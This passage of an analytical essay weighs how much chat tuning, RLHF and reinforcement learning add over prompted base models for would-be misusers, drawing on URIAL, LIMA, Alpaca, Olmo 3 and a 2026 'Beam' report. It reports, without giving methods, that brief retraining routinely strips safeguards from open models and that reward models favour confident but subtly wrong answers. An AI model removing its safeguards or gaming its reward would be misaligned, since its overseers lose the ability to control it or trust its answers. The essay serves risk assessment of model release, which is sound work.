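*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later tested the same prompt, URIAL, on more models, with less favorable results. It compared base models using URIAL with their developers' tuned versions on MT-Bench, a common test in which each request has a follow-up. The prompted models were competitive on the opening request, but only Mistral 7B and the larger Llama 2 matched their tuned versions. Lin and colleagues had tested both of those, so their choice of models probably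 made prompting look better than it generally is.

The prompted models did significantly worse than the tuned ones on the follow-up requests, probably because each of URIAL's examples contains only one question and answer. Using whole conversations as examples, as Askell and colleagues did, could fix this. Until someone does, the weakness matters most for misuse that involves a lot of back and forth, such as planning something complicated or corresponding with a victim.

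Lin and colleagues found that open models, including those given the URIAL prompt, lagged behind OpenAI's models on code, mathematics and science. They thought tuning might still be necessary for coding.

### Whether training adds knowledge or style

The success of short prompts fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that an assistant's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining and that later training mainly sets its style. The name comes from the 2023 paper on LIMA, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

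Lin and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing a chat model with its base model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They had the chat model write an answer. At each point, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked which token it rated most likely to come next. For the smaller Llama 2, the chat model's choice was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements were over words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The base model would usually have chosen the same words to state the facts.

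These numbers make the two models look more alike than they would seem to a user. The base model never had to write an answer by itself, because at every step it continued the chat model's text. The models disagreed most on the early tokens, which can decide what kind of answer follows. Changing a small share of tokens can therefore make a large difference to a user, such as when a single "cannot" turns help into a refusal.

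Bai and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in mathematical form. As they trained a model with RLHF, they tracked its reward score and its Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, from the starting model. D is zero when the two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different. For much of the training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to √D.

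This is what one would expect if the model had changed only a little. Call the size of the change ε. For small changes, D grows with the square of the change, so D ≈ aε², while the score grows in direct proportion to it, so the gain is about bε. Substituting for ε gives

gain in score ≈ (b / √a) × √D.

Bai and colleagues tentatively suggested that this pattern might mark the stage at which RLHF concentrates a model on some of the things it already does, without teaching it new skills. They also noted that the learning curves resembled those produced by sampling many answers from the original model and keeping the best. However, they called the distinction between new and old skills subtle and perhaps ill-defined, and the shape of a curve is limited evidence that a model has learned no new skills.

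Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) is the most thorough attempt to reproduce an assistant's answers by prompting its base model. They worked mainly with the smaller Llama 2 and its chat version, and used two sets of questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on disputed matters, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The other set has 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is.

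Training is known to make a chat model's answers to the same question much more alike than a base model's, which could mean that it suppresses useful information. To check, the study drew five answers from the base model for each answer from the chat model, and used GPT-4 to judge how much of each base answer the chat answer covered. Base answers that contained something new were usually poor. On disputed questions, the base model mostly said yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. A single long chat answer tended to cover the useful content of several short base answers and leave out the low-quality content.

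In principle, someone with only the base model could get much the same information by asking several times and combining the answers. But they would have to recognize which answers were bad, and a person who knows the subject will do this far better than a beginner.

Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers, giving it more and more help. They measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct words two answers shared by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring word endings. Two answers with 100 distinct words each, 50 of them shared, would score 50 / 150, or 0.33. For each question, they used the closest of the base model's five attempts. The results on ConflictingQA, with GPT-4's ratings out of 5, were as follows.

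| What the base model received | Helpfulness | Depth | Closest overlap with the chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question in a simple template | 2.21 | 1.49 | 0.11 |
| URIAL's three examples, with human-written answers | 4.00 | 3.18 | 0.24 |
| The same examples, with the chat model's answers | 4.29 | 3.77 | 0.26 |
| The chat model's answers to three similar questions | 4.41 | 4.00 | 0.27 |
| Examples, plus a summary of the chat model's answer to this very question | 4.38 | 3.99 | 0.31 |
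| (The chat model itself) | 4.78 | 4.48 | 0.36 |

The chat model's own answers to the same question overlapped by 0.36 on average. When given a summary, the base model's best attempt came fairly close to that, and it came closer on the open-ended questions, at 0.33 against 0.34. Lake and colleagues concluded that this kind of training captures the useful part of what a base model can already do and doesn't extend it.

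The comparison favors the base model because it sets the best of its five attempts against an average. The average attempt with a summary scored only 0.25. Word overlap is also a crude measure, although GPT-4 and the researchers mostly agreed that the closest imitations matched in content.

The larger problem with applying this experiment to misuse is that the closest imitations depended on a summary of the answer the chat model had already given. Anyone who has that answer has no need to imitate it. The experiment is good evidence that the base model can write such an answer, which is what Lake and colleagues set out to test, but poor evidence that a person with only the base model could get it.

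The row with human-written examples is the fairest for that purpose. If the points on GPT-4's scale are evenly spaced, those examples closed (4.00 − 2.21) / (4.78 − 2.21), or 70%, of the gap in helpfulness and 57% of the gap in depth. On the open-ended questions, they closed 68% and 47%. That is a little more than the half that prompting closed for GPT-3, but ratings and log-odds are such different scales that the similarity may be a coincidence.

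Even those examples drew on trained assistants. Lin and colleagues adapted URIAL's general instructions from Llama 2's chat model and styled the example answers after what they noticed people liked about ChatGPT's. A developer that wants to know what its new assistant adds can ignore this, since the prompt is already public. It matters more when the baseline is a world without helpfulness research, where people would have had to work out what a good answer from an assistant looks like. They could have made some progress by prompting with invented conversations, as Askell and colleagues did in 2021.

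### What ratings cannot show

Lin and colleagues checked GPT-4's ratings against human judgment and found that people agreed with 87.8% of its choices between two answers, which supports using GPT-4 in place of human readers. But nobody tried to carry out what the answers advised, so the ratings only measure how helpful an answer looks.

People easily misjudge how helpful a model's answers are. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. A reward model trained on such preferences scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. Askell and colleagues found that contractors rated models with 13 and 52 billion parameters about equally, but didn't believe the models were equally capable. They attributed the similar ratings to the contractors' training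 and their incentive to finish quickly.

Style can inflate an assistant's lead over a base model. In the ConflictingQA comparison, the chat model's answers were about twice as long as those of the base model with URIAL, and more thorough answers score higher for depth, but someone who wants a convincing two-line message for a fraud doesn't need depth. When Lin and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 2 ordinary examples with plain answers, its helpfulness rating rose only from 3.05 to 3.32, compared with 4.22 for URIAL's restyled examples. The restyled examples may have drawn better information out of the model, since its accuracy ratings rose too, or they may partly have led GPT-4 to rate the same information more highly.

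Ratings can also understate the assistant's lead, because small differences add up over a long task. Suppose a hypothetical task has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 35% of attempts, while an assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 60%. A reader who rated the steps one by one would hardly notice the difference. But if the user can check each step and ask again when it is wrong, the advantage almost disappears, because they need an average of about 11.1 requests with the base model and 10.5 with the assistant. Checking takes knowledge, so using the base model could be a large disadvantage for a beginner but would matter little to an expert.

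The rating scale also left almost no room for a better model to score higher, because the chat model's answers to the open-ended questions already scored 4.94 for helpfulness and 5.00 for clarity. The gap between a prompted base model and a very good assistant may therefore be larger than these scores show.

Ratings of danger have the same weakness as ratings of helpfulness. In 2024 Wang and colleagues reported that prompted base models gave answers about as risky, on their rating scale, as those of chat models retrained for malicious purposes. If that is right, a well-prompted base model complies with harmful requests about as readily as a maliciously retrained assistant, but the ratings don't show whether the help would work. OpenAI also found it hard to judge harm from the text alone while developing InstructGPT. Its contractors originally marked answers as potentially harmful, but Ouyang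 and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

The ratings are probably most informative about harms that consist of writing, such as propaganda, because these depend mostly on how readers respond. Even then, GPT-4 is a poor substitute for the people a propagandist wants to persuade. For harms that require someone to build or break something, the ratings are of very little use in estimating the chance of success.

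### Newer models

Tests with right answers avoid some of these problems. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know the statistics of the American population, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age, sex and income. The researchers read the models' probabilities for each possible answer directly, so the length and politeness of a response could not affect the score. They then compared these probabilities with those in large national surveys. A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 100 means the model's figures are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's.

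In an appendix, Plečko and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of five models on 94 of these tasks. The models came from Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Overall, each tuned version did at least as well as its base model. Tuning raised the score from zero on some individual tasks and lowered the score on a smaller number. All the models did badly, and the researchers called the effect of instruction tuning insubstantial.

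The tuned models' small advantage is roughly what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but it is hard to interpret because the base models had to answer without any examples. Some of them may have failed because they were bad at picking a letter from a list of options. A few examples in the prompt might have removed the difference, as they did in the tests by Bai and colleagues. Population statistics are also very different from the information a criminal would want.

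Plečko and colleagues also tried to add the missing knowledge by training two already tuned models on 2,500 invented life stories that reflected the real survey data. When they repeated the tests, scores rose on some tasks and fell on others. This fits the view that light training is a poor way to add knowledge. However, the models had to infer the statistics from the stories, and stating the facts outright might have worked better.

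It has also become harder to say what counts as a base model. Lin and colleagues could state that their three base models had not been tuned on instruction data, but some developers now mix such data into pretraining. Alibaba's 2023 technical report on its first Qwen models describes doing this to improve performance. Web pages written since ChatGPT's release also contain many conversations with chatbots, so a base model can pick up an assistant's habits even if its developer doesn't deliberately add instruction data.

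A base model of this kind has already had some helpfulness training. It should be easier to use without a clever prompt, so the finished assistant adds less. A company that has published the base model and is deciding whether to publish the assistant can fairly count only that smaller difference. But the difference understates the effect of helpfulness research as a whole, because the research also helped make the base model easier to use. In the invented example with 1,000 would-be misusers, 900 got nothing from the base model because they couldn't prompt it. If a newer base model answers plain requests, many of those 900 can use it, and some of the misuse that the example attributes to assistants would begin when the company releases the base model.

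There is least evidence about the most capable models. Lake and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters, and they warned that much larger models, or models with more extensive training, might behave differently. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on them. Some developers of open-weight models also withhold the base version. Plečko and colleagues couldn't include Microsoft's Phi-4 in their comparison because the company had released only the tuned model, citing safety concerns about the base model. A misuser who wants to avoid Phi-4's harmlessness training therefore has to retrain the released version or use a different model.

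## What reinforcement learning adds for reasoning and agent tasks

OpenAI argued in 2022 that InstructGPT's training was too small, next to pretraining, to have taught GPT-3 much that was new. That reasoning doesn't carry over to models whose post-training is very large. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 processors for about 22 days. It then spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning with roughly 10,500 processors of the same type, and the model made over 100 million practice attempts at tasks. In processor-days, the two stages compare as follows:

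pretraining: 6,144 × 21.9 ≈ 135,000

reinforcement learning: 10,500 × 28 ≈ 294,000

About four-fifths of the processors in the later stage were generating attempts rather than updating the model, so processor time overstates how much the model learned. The training was still substantial, and test scores were rising with no sign of a plateau.

The rewards also differ from those in RLHF. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether software passes its tests, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This method could in principle take a model well beyond what its base version can do, and researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it does.

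### What repeated attempts are worth

If a base model solves a problem once in twenty attempts, it already has the ability in some sense. A measure called pass@k makes this precise. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others. One answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, and all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

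pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 5% and k = 32, this gives 1 − 0.95^32 = 1 − 0.19, or about 81%.

Only someone who can recognise the right answer among the 32 can reach that 81%. A novice who can't has to pick more or less at random, and a random pick is right 5% of the time however many answers the model writes. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model's mistakes are so scattered that the right answer still comes up most often, which is unlikely when only 5% of answers are right.

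Training that raises p itself therefore helps the novice most. If it raises p from 5% to 60%, the novice gains 55 percentage points, while an expert willing to read 32 answers gains about 19, from 81% to nearly 100%. The difference is smaller for tasks where a novice can test the answer. A novice can run a program to see whether it crashes, and a fraudster can send a message to see whether it works. But testing only helps when failure has minor consequences, and a failed crime may cost money or alert the police.

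The formula applies to the success rate on a single problem, not to an average across problems. A model that always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but it still solves only 5% of them after 32 attempts at each.

### Whether base models catch up

The best-known evidence for the older view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after this kind of training. For mathematics, it used base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with problems ranging from school word problems to AIME, a hard American competition.

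With one attempt, the trained models won. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. A further experiment followed the smallest Qwen model through training, with these results in percent:

| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Olympiad-level problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | Easier problems, pass@1 | pass@256 |
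|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but longer training slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues took the hardest school problems the base model had solved, read the reasoning behind its correct answers, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems.

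The single-attempt gap in this table probably exaggerates what training adds for a skilled user. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base models no worked examples, and the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers that a few examples in the prompt might have fixed. Their programming and image tests are less relevant here because they started from models that already had some post-training.

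Several replies dispute the conclusion. One of the earliest, ProRL (2025), reported that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if it runs long enough. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the falling pass@256 scores. Once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its chance of solving it in 256 attempts is already practically 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives, so the model no longer solves some other problems even in 256 attempts.

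In one run, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the problems raised pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt, only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Pass@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, however, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

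A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true chance of success were 0.2% per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time (0.998^256 ≈ 0.60). Some abilities that appear new after reinforcement learning may therefore be ones the base model already had but very rarely showed. This difference doesn't matter to someone who would never sample hundreds of answers.

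Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It scores each attempt at a problem against the model's other attempts, so if they all fail, the model has nothing to learn from. They added a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could do, then resumed reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five starting models, some of them already tuned, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning.

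Part of that gain presumably came from the teacher model. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, expanded the set of problems the trained model could solve. Distillation is a form of post-training, so even their evidence doesn't support the claim that post-training can only bring out abilities the base model already has.

Two small studies from November 2026 give some support to the older view of reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives but doesn't reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a synthetic test of diagnosing faults in AI training runs. Training on 1,200 worked examples raised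 a model's score on the hard part from 0.31 to 0.79, and 60 steps of reinforcement learning then added no detectable improvement on similar tasks. But 60 steps is a very short run, so the result is weak evidence about training on Beam's scale.

### Better single answers without training

A base model might also give a novice better answers without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a way of drawing answers that favours those to which the base model assigns the highest overall probability. If a model gives one complete answer a 40% chance and two others 30% each, raising these numbers to the fourth power and rescaling them increases the first answer's chance to 61%. Listing every possible answer is impossible, so the method approximates this by repeatedly rewriting the end of a draft and tending to keep the more probable version.

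On short mathematics problems, base models sampled this way came close to matching versions trained with reinforcement learning, and on short programming problems the base models could do better. The method needs no answer key or expert to choose among answers, which weakens the claim that a novice is limited to the base model's ordinary success rate. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) also interprets gains from this kind of sampling as drawing out reasoning ability the model already has.

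The method can't help with problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, because it makes that answer even more likely. It also takes considerably more compute than ordinary sampling, according to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026). A novice would need someone else to package the software, much as novices can use prompts that specialists have written. The tests covered single answers, not long projects.

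### Beam before and after post-training

Beam allows a comparison at a much larger scale. Reflection AI tested the model before and after post-training, and four tests have the same name in both sets of results. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Base model | Final model | Fewest attempts the base model would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.4 | 90.6 | 2 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 63.7 | 97.7 | 4 |
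| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 49.2 | 81.6 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (the same, in nine programming languages) | 32.1 | 78.3 | 4 |

The last column is calculated from the formula for pass@k, assuming that every problem is equally hard. For a given average p, repeated attempts help most in that case, so the column gives a lower limit on the number of attempts the base model needs to match the final one. On SWE-bench Multilingual, three attempts would give at most 1 − 0.679³ = 69% and four at most 79%, so the base model needs at least four. The real number is probably much larger. If the olympiad problems had been equally hard, the small Qwen base model would have solved practically all of them in 256 attempts, but it solved 69%.

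Two other pairs of scores aren't comparable because the test versions were different or unspecified. On SWE-Bench Pro, the base model scored 28.4% on an unspecified version, while the final model scored 66.1% on the original public set and 76.5% on a hard subset of the revised one. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the base model scored 48.1% on the Lite version, and the final model scored 80.1% on version 2.1.

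The base and final models also took the matched tests under different conditions. The final model could reason at great length before answering. On the software tests, the base model had no official format for using tools, so Reflection AI let it write its commands as plain text. Some of the gap may be due to these differences rather than to the models' ability.

Beam's base model is also unusually strong. Before testing it, Reflection AI gave it midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that included worked programming problems, questions with answers, and step-by-step examples of working through a software project. The base model scored 63.7% on AIME 2026, while base models from DeepSeek, Nvidia and Xiaomi, all with more total parameters, scored 1.9%, 3.2% and 11.5%. On the software tests, the DeepSeek and Nvidia models couldn't use the plain-text command format. Someone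 who starts with one of those models would gain much more from switching to an assistant model than someone who starts with Beam's base version.

Beam also improved at some tasks it hadn't practised. Reflection AI included no web-search tasks in the first 83% of the reinforcement learning, but Beam's score on a test of finding obscure facts online rose from 50.1% at an early measurement to 57.9% by the end of that period. If skills transfer this readily, a developer who leaves harmful tasks out of the training can't assume the model won't get better at them.

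### Long tasks

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how quickly small errors add up in such work. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake is final, t steps succeed with probability p^t. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is therefore about

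H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task.

Resampling is a poor substitute for reliability on long tasks. For example, if a task has 50 steps and a trained model gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 61% of its attempts (0.99^50). A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.5% (0.9^50), and 32 full attempts give it only a 15% chance of finishing at least once. It would need about 180 attempts to match the trained model's chance on a single attempt. A user who knows enough to check and repeat individual steps can avoid most of these extra attempts, but not if the model consistently gets a step wrong. *LEAD* (2026) reports that this problem persists even with majority voting.

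Resampling single searches also fails on tasks where one search depends on the result of another. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up who the director is and then search for that person. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 100 questions of this type, allowing 64 attempts with up to five searches each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had not solved before and failed one it had solved before. On mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the training, it gained three problems and lost three.

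The study calls the gain on search questions substantial, but it amounts to only a few questions. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed answers would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so the study measures what reinforcement learning adds to an assistant.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger gains on more tasks. With eight attempts and the full number of turns, training raised a small Qwen model's success from 48.3% to 59.0% on programming and from 33.5% to 46.0% on database queries. With only a quarter of the turns, training lowered the programming score from 34.0% to 29.2% and left the database score at 23.1%. They call the starting models base models, but these had probably already received some post-training, since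 Alibaba normally adds "Base" to the names of its pretrained versions and these names lack it.

Unexpectedly, the gain came from recovering after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situation, the trained one chose the better next step slightly less than half the time. But from situations in which the researchers had inserted an error, it completed 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. The simple formula does not account for this recovery because it treats every error as final.

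Recovery from errors matters a great deal for misuse by novices. An expert using a base model can notice a mistake and step in, but a novice often can't, so an agent that corrects itself supplies part of the expertise the novice lacks. In a simple, related test, Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total. Ordinary models made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier mistakes, and larger models were just as affected, while models trained to reason before answering were largely unaffected. DeepSeek's V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. That comparison combines the effect of training with the effect of writing out reasoning.

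These results also narrow the original dispute. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models reach previously inaccessible solutions by improving skills they already have. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that the trained agent's individual actions were fairly typical of the starting model, but the complete sequences were far less likely under it. A model can be capable of every step in a long task and still almost never produce the complete sequence, which is the only useful result.

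### Narrow and broad meanings of helpfulness training

How much helpfulness training adds now depends on whether the term covers only chat tuning (instruction tuning and RLHF) or also reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and distillation from stronger models.

Lake and colleagues' experiments suggest that the older finding holds up fairly well for chat tuning alone. For helpfulness training in the broad sense, the finding looks wrong on long tasks, where even a skilled user gains a lot. In the invented example with 1,000 would-be misusers, skilled prompters accounted for only 3 of the 48 additional successes. Their share would be much larger if the task took 50 steps and only the trained model could reliably finish it.

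Chat tuning and agent training are partly separable. Reflection AI trained one version of Beam for reasoning and agent work and another for alignment, then merged them. The agent version began with a short round of supervised training that taught it a chat format and how to call tools. This step isn't strictly necessary, since the method DeepSeek introduced with R1 applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Capable agents could therefore have appeared without much of the research on chat tuning, though they might have been awkward to use.

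An estimate of how much RLHF research adds to misuse should therefore leave out most of the improvement in agents that comes from reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, but all of that improvement matters when a company is deciding whether to publish a finished agent whose base model is already public. Midtraining makes both estimates harder, as instruction data in pretraining does, because part of the improvement then appears in the base model's scores.

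## What it costs others to train a base model to be helpful

A company that has published a base model can still keep its assistant private, but this does little to stop misuse if someone else can cheaply add the missing training. In the invented example, 900 of the 1,000 would-be misusers can't prompt a base model, and presumably very few of them could train one. But one capable person who trains the model and posts the result online gives all of them an assistant. If no other assistant existed and an equally good copy appeared after three months, keeping the original private would prevent 12 successful misuses in total, at the example's rate of 4 a month.

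People do share such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

A low cost is much weaker evidence about whether the research mattered. Copying might be cheap only because researchers published the method, or because assistants already exist to copy from.

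### Early prices

OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT show how little computing the training needed. Ouyang and colleagues counted in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, supervised tuning took 4.9, and the RLHF model took 60:

supervised tuning: 4.9 / 3,640 ≈ 0.13%

RLHF: 60 / 3,640 ≈ 1.6%

These shares leave out the contractors, who wrote examples and also ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting the data also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but give no amount. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so outsiders couldn't repeat the training on their own computers, however cheap it was.

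That changed in early 2023, when researchers got access to Meta's LLaMA base models. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford team turned the smallest of them, with 7 billion parameters, into an assistant for under $600. The team started from 175 requests and answers written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an assistant trained with RLHF, produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Tuning LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Five of the team's students then compared the two assistants' answers to requests for things like emails and social media posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times, though the team noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003.

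Taori and colleagues accepted that publishing their recipe would let more people, including bad actors, build such models, though they hoped it would also prompt work on defences. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add minimal further risk because the recipe was so simple. This is reasonable for the data and code, but it assumes the recipe is already public, so it can't show that publishing the recipe was harmless. The team later took down their public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, and said it had mostly served its purpose. The demo was the only part that people without technical skills could use, so closing it may have stopped more potential misusers than withholding the code would have.

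Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, got by with far fewer examples and copied none of them from an assistant. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 requests and answers. Of these, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 200 were the researchers' own, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The paper doesn't give the cost of the training, but a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token. With 750,000 tokens and 15 passes through the data, that gives

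6 × 65 billion × 750,000 × 15 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or 0.05 petaflop/s-days, about a hundredth of InstructGPT's supervised stage.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples. Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. A weakness of these ratings, as is usual for such ratings, is that nobody tried to act on the answers.

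LIMA's small dataset included 13 examples of declining a harmful request. The resulting model still gave unsafe answers to 4 of the 10 test requests that had malicious intent. Training a helpful-only model would have been slightly easier, because those 13 examples could have been left out.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, showed that even poorly chosen training can make a base model follow instructions. They trained the smaller Llama 2 on LIMA's answers without the requests, and had an AI judge compare it with a version trained on both. A 50% win rate would mean the judge rated the two equally. The answers-only model won 43.3% of comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. A version trained only to write poems from titles won about 23% and would write ordinary recipes or biographies when asked. Training on chess games didn't help.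 With no training, the base model won 24.4% when three handwritten rules adjusted its word probabilities.

Their explanation is that the base model already matches answers to requests. Given a request, it gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer to some other request about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did. But it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either. The base model's 2.4% exaggerates the effect of the training, because its prompt contained no worked examples. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that instruction tuning would have stayed undiscovered for long, since anyone who tuned a base model to write poetry might have stumbled on a crude version of it.

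### Prices in 2025 and 2026

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed costs for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the weights, data and code for every stage. The reasoning model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, including nine days of post-training. At the paper's assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, this cost $2.75 million.

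The nine days include a lot of trial and error. For the supervised stage, the team tried four settings, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. Someone following the published recipe could run only the best one, which would cost 256 × 36 × $2, or about $18,000, 0.7% of the total. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price.

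*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, gives a lower figure. It reports that post-training took roughly 4,000 of about 250,000 processor-hours, at an assumed €2 each. That is about €8,000, or 1.6% of the total, the same share as InstructGPT's RLHF. The match is partly coincidence, because this share counts hours rather than operations, and the processors ran at less than a tenth of their peak speed during post-training.

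Beam's reinforcement learning was on a much larger scale than Olmo's. It took about 294,000 processor-days, which would cost $14 million at $2 per processor-hour, or more if Beam used a newer, more expensive type of processor than Olmo did.

| Training | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters: data and tuning (2023) | under $600 |
| EngGPT2: all post-training (2026) | €8,000 |
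| Olmo 3, 32 billion: one supervised run (2025) | $18,000 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion: extra reinforcement learning (2025) | $226,000 |
| Beam, 501 billion: reinforcement learning (2026) | $14 million |

The models differ greatly in size and quality, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. A small group can afford chat tuning, and one person with some savings can afford it for a small model. Only companies and governments can afford reinforcement learning on Beam's scale. Withholding a chat-tuned version of a public base model therefore does very little to hinder misusers, but withholding an agent like Beam could hinder them a lot, at least until a rival publishes something similar.

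For most misusers, removing the refusals from an open assistant is even cheaper. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work in which at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undid safeguards designed to resist such tampering. The cost of training a base model to be helpful matters mainly when the base model is much better than any open assistant.

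### Methods, datasets and borrowed answers

Someone making a cheap copy of an assistant can use published methods, public datasets and an existing assistant's answers. Methods for every stage, including reinforcement learning, are now public, and Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that the basic method was never much of an obstacle. Public datasets save the copier the work of writing examples. LIMA's examples came largely from websites that had nothing to do with AI, so a similar dataset could have existed without any assistants. However, the researchers wrote and selected answers to suit a helpful AI assistant, so they already had some idea of what one should sound like.

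Training on answers from an existing assistant is different, because somebody must first have trained that assistant. Alpaca cost under $600 only because OpenAI had already paid for contractors, reward models and RLHF. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their model depended "directly and critically" on existing work. The same dependence can be hard to see in a public dataset. Ettinger and colleagues replaced some of the answers in Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data with ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so anyone who trains on that data also relies on OpenAI's work.

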